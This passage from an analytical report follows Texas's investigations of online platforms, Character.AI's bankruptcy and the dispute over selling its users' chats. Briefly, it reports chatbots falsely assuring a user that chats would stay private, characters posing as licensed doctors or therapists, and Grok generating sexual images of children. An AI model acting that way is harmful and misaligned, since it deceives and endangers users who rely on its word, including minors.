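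Paxton presented this as an expansion of his SCOPE Act investigation and said that Discord "has a legal obligation to prevent minors from being exposed to these evils". The closest obligation in the SCOPE Act is the duty to filter harmful content, which the Austin court had blocked more than a year earlier. Even if in force, that duty would cover only part of the demand, because it includes grooming and sexual exploitation but does not name extremism or addictive design.

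The DTPA offered a firmer basis for the demand. If Discord had told parents that its platform was safe, internal documents about grooming or extremist groups might show that it knew this was false. Paxton's lawsuit the following May took roughly that approach. Under the reasoning in the PFLAG case, a reasonable belief that Discord had such documents would probably have justified asking for them.

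### What the companies answered

No company's formal answer to any of the three rounds of demands is public. It is also unclear which companies answered, or whether any of them got more time or a narrower demand. The second demand to Discord covered such different subjects that it doesn't show whether Discord had answered the first. The confidentiality rules would hide a full response as well as a partial one, so the lack of public answers is not a sign that the companies refused.

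There is also no public sign that any company challenged a demand in court. That absence means somewhat more, because a challenge would normally leave a public record, though a petition in a county court can escape notice. The closest thing to a public dispute is a June 2026 filing in which Texas argued that the federal children's privacy law does not excuse Discord from handing over data about users under 13 (MLex's *Texas argues for lower injunction standard against Discord on safety settings* (2026)). Texas had sued Discord three weeks earlier, so the argument may well concern ordinary discovery in that lawsuit.

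## What followed for Character.AI and the other companies

By early December 2026, two years after the announcement, Texas had brought no publicly known lawsuit against Character Technologies and had not announced an end to its investigation. The company had changed its service considerably and then gone bankrupt. Texas had sued over two of the other fourteen platforms, Discord and WhatsApp, but only the Discord case was about minors.

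### Character.AI's changes for minors

On 12 December 2024, the day Paxton announced his investigations, Character Technologies announced a separate language model for users under 18, with tighter limits on romantic and sexual content. It also promised parental controls and a notification for users who had spent an hour on the service. The parental controls arrived in March 2025 as a weekly e-mail telling parents how long their teenager had used Character.AI and which characters the teenager had talked with most. The e-mail does not include the chats, and parents receive it only if the teenager enters their address. If the SCOPE Act covers Character.AI, this tool probably falls short because it doesn't give parents any control.

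Character.AI made its largest change in October 2025, when it said it would end open-ended chat for minors within a month. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes the company as calling its steps "more conservative than our peers".

There is little evidence that the Texas investigation caused these changes. Retraining a model takes longer than a day, so Character.AI was almost certainly working on the December 2024 measures before Paxton's announcement. Megan Garcia's lawsuit that October is a more likely cause. Character.AI released the parental controls about two months after its answers to Texas were due, but it had promised them before it could have answered any of the state's questions.

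By October 2025, more families had sued Character Technologies, the Federal Trade Commission had ordered it and six other companies to explain how they protected minors from harm by chatbots, and several states were investigating. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) traces the state investigations to the 2024 wrongful death lawsuit. Texas's August 2025 demand about chatbots posing as therapists may have added to the pressure on the company, but nothing public suggests it was decisive.

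### Kentucky's lawsuit

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies on 8 January 2026, two days after the Texas families told a court they had reached a settlement. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* also names the company's two founders as defendants. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, summarizes two of the allegations: that the company failed to get verifiable parental consent for children under 13, and that it used minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model and concealed this. Paxton had raised consent and data sharing thirteen months earlier, so Kentucky's suit covers some of the issues Texas was already investigating.

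Kentucky's complaint also contains a figure relevant to one of Texas's questions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), company records showed more than 21.6 million American accounts by March 2025, including more than 2.1 million with a declared age under 18. Texas has about 9% of the country's population, so its share of these minors' accounts would be roughly 190,000. The true number of Texan minors could be lower, because some people open several accounts, or higher, because some minors register as adults. If the SCOPE Act covers Character.AI, the declared ages would make these users "known minors".

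In an October 2026 notice to the bankruptcy court, 40 attorneys general said that Kentucky's attorney general was still the only one suing the company. Texas did not sign the notice, but Paxton's office normally announces its lawsuits and has not announced one against the company. The attorneys general also cited a May 2026 action by Pennsylvania's medical board over a character that allegedly presented itself as a licensed doctor. Texas had been asking about similar behaviour since August 2025.

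### The bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes or sells its business under court supervision. In Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company attributes its lack of cash to high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". CBS News reported that the company's chief executive, Colin Adams, also blamed "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Neither explanation separates the cost of dealing with regulators from the costs of the family lawsuits and of running the service.

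Two days later the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia filed their notice. They had been negotiating safety and privacy terms with the company but had not reached agreement before it went bankrupt. They wanted any buyer to accept conditions including:

- age checks that do not rely only on the birthdate a user enters;
- limits on minors' open-ended chats;
- removal of characters that present themselves as therapists, doctors or lawyers;
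- no training of AI models on chats beyond what users and parents had validly agreed to;
- a chance for all users to delete their data before a sale.

The states considered Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors inadequate. They argued that it applied only to users the company had correctly identified as minors and did not cover a feature called Stories. The ban was also voluntary, so a new owner could reverse it. A binding agreement or court order could have prevented that, but Texas had obtained neither after two years of investigation.

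### The dispute over selling users' chats

The company's most sensitive asset was its users' conversations. Users had written to its characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and the company had linked each chat to a profile and technical data such as an IP address. The states argued that a long chat history can reveal enough about someone's job, home and location to identify them even after the company removes their name.

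It is disputed whether the company had promised to keep these chats. The states point to its privacy policy, which said "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." But the policy also allowed the company to transfer personal information if someone bought the business. The company could argue that the two are consistent because it did not routinely sell data, and an app's accounts naturally go with the app when it is sold.

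The U.S. Trustee's office, the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog, called the policy "ambiguous" and noted that the company had revised it on 1 July, while it was already looking for a buyer (Smalley, 2026: *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). The office wanted the company to disclose the earlier versions and how it had told users about the changes. It also quoted a chatbot that had assured a user that nothing they wrote would be shared without permission. A user might reasonably believe such a reply, even though it is not a contract. The Texas Attorney General's office had complained about the same kind of false assurance in August 2025.

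The trustee and the states both wanted the court to appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the judge on how a sale would affect customers. Bankruptcy law provides for one when a company has told customers it will not transfer their data. Bot Mutiny argued that the provision did not apply because Character.AI's policy permitted transfers. Judge Brendan Shannon ordered the appointment anyway. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026) describes the ombudsman's task as reviewing any sale that involves accounts, chat data, sensitive personal information or AI-related assets. The trustee chose Lucy Thomson, a data privacy specialist.

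Meanwhile, on 14 November, Character Technologies selected a $10 million opening bid for the app and its data from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed the day before. In late November, 42 attorneys general objected. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), the proposed contract would have let the buyer resell the data and would not have required it to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honour users' requests to delete their data. The contract also named no parent company or investors.

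Shannon accepted the bidder on condition that it reveal its backer, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026). The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The trustee and the ombudsman then withdrew their objections to the choice of bidder, Giella reported, but the states continued to object. Knowing who owns a buyer helps a court decide whether the buyer is trustworthy, but it doesn't limit what the buyer may do with the chats.

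### The auction

Character Technologies held the auction on 1 December and announced the result the next day in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay $20 million, mainly for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property.

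The company also stated that it would not transfer the accounts of users under 18 or any data associated with them. This was a major concession. On the eve of the auction, Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, had reported that the $10 million deal put no privacy limits on the buyer. The announced terms meet only some of the states' requests:

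| What the states wanted | What the company has announced |
|---|---|
| Leave out minors' chats | No accounts or data of under-18 users will transfer |
| Leave out other sensitive data | Other users' chat histories will transfer with their accounts |
| Leave out models trained on sensitive data | The AI models are part of the sale |
| Make the buyer honour privacy choices and deletion requests | The buyer is "committed" to existing privacy standards, with no specific terms given |

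The exclusion may miss many minors. The states think the company likely misclassified a significant amount of minors' data as adult data because it did not check ages adequately from 2022 to 2025. Minors such as B.R. in the Texas family suit probably registered as older than they were, and their chats could still go to the buyer unless the company has since identified them as minors.

Jones points out that deleting a conversation does not remove what a model has already learned from it, and that people can sometimes recover personal information from a trained model. Some regulators' orders have therefore covered models as well as data. In 2022, for example, the Federal Trade Commission obtained an order requiring the weight-loss company WW International to destroy children's data and any models built with it. The states cited such orders and asked Shannon to exclude models trained on sensitive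 data. That would protect users better than deleting the chats alone, but it could also remove much of the app's value to buyers and leave less money for creditors.

The sale is not final. Shannon has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company hopes to complete both deals around the end of the month. If the Smirks and Pangs deal fails, Immersive Holdings is next in line to buy the app.

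### Why Texas's absence matters

Texas did not join the October notice or the November objection. Jones's partial list of the court's docket shows no separate Texas filing, though Texas could have filed something that is not on the list. This is surprising because Paxton had cited the SCOPE Act's limits on sharing minors' data when he opened the investigation. His office has given no public reason. It may have preferred to act alone, or seen little to add to a filing by 42 other attorneys general. Minors in Texas will still benefit from the exclusion of under-18 accounts if the court approves it.

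Texas can continue to investigate Character Technologies during the company's bankruptcy. A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits and debt collection against a company, but federal law makes an exception for governments enforcing public safety or consumer protection laws. Texas can therefore also sue the company, seek an order changing how it operates, and ask a court to set a penalty. It could collect that penalty only through the bankruptcy, by filing a claim alongside other creditors. Governments normally have 180 days to file, which in this case means until April 2027.

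A penalty would have limited practical value. At the SCOPE Act's maximum of $10,000 per violation, violations involving 6,000 minors could cost $60 million, more than the two winning bids combined. The company also wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of existing claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If Shannon agrees, the new owner would probably not be responsible for penalties over the company's past conduct. It would still have to follow Texas law in running the app, so Texas may achieve more by pressing the buyer for enforceable protections than by seeking money from the old company. Kentucky can also pursue its lawsuit against the founders, whom the company's bankruptcy does not ordinarily protect.

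### Discord

Of the Texas investigations, the one into Discord most clearly led to a lawsuit, which Paxton filed in May 2026. The suit accuses Discord of misleading people about its safety and of violating the SCOPE Act. Texas is seeking civil penalties and, as Crowell & Moring noted, age verification.

The temporary injunction that Texas and Discord agreed to in July 2026 requires age verification and other safety measures, according to Rowe. Texas may have gained more through this agreement than it could have won under the SCOPE Act, because the Austin court had blocked that law's only age-verification rule. Discord already had age checks in Britain, so extending them to Texas may have seemed cheaper than fighting over a temporary order.

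This is the most concrete result so far at any of the fifteen platforms, and a court can enforce it, unlike Character.AI's voluntary changes. It doesn't establish that Discord broke the law, which is a question for the trial. It is also unclear how much the December 2024 questions contributed to the suit.

### The other thirteen platforms

Texas sued Meta and WhatsApp in May 2026 over the privacy of messages, not the treatment of minors. The suit shows that the state is still examining a company on the original list, but it is not evidence that the investigation of minors' data found a violation at WhatsApp.

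For the remaining twelve platforms, which include Instagram and Reddit, there is no public record of a lawsuit, a settlement or a formal closing of the December 2024 investigation. Some of them may have fixed violations during the TDPSA's cure period and so avoided a suit under that law. The office may also have found no violation, or stopped working on some of the cases. Public information doesn't show which of these happened.

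### Lawsuits outside the fifteen and the question of motive

Paxton has also sued companies that were not on the list. He sued the gaming platform Roblox in November 2025 and later Snap, the maker of Snapchat, accusing both of misleading parents about the dangers of their products. His October 2026 suit against OpenAI relies partly on the SCOPE Act, as do the Discord case and the older TikTok case. OpenAI, rather than Character.AI, is therefore the first chatbot company Texas is known to have sued under the Act.

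The OpenAI suit raised questions about Paxton's motives. He filed it on 23 October, eleven days before the U.S. Senate election in which he was a candidate. Klibanoff noted that Elon Musk was "fueling" Paxton's campaign and that OpenAI is one of Musk's main competitors. Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X. X was not among the fifteen platforms in 2024, and no Texas lawsuit against X or xAI over minors is publicly known. The Illinois Attorney General says that a bipartisan group of attorneys general pressed xAI in 2026 to stop Grok from generating sexual images of children and of people who had not consented.

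*Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* (Kite, 2026) reports that Paxton's office presents the OpenAI case as consumer protection. The allegations could be correct regardless of why Paxton filed when he did.

The case for a political motive is weaker for the original investigations. Paxton announced them four months before he declared his Senate candidacy, and he included Rumble, a video site popular with conservatives. X's absence from the list is weak evidence of such a motive, since YouTube and Snapchat were missing too. The timing of the OpenAI suit and Musk's support for Paxton are better grounds for suspicion, but they do not show that Musk influenced the decision to sue.

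Paxton ran for the Senate instead of seeking another term as attorney general, so a successor will take office in January 2027. That person will inherit the Discord trial and the OpenAI case, and will have about three months to file any claim for penalties in Character Technologies' bankruptcy.
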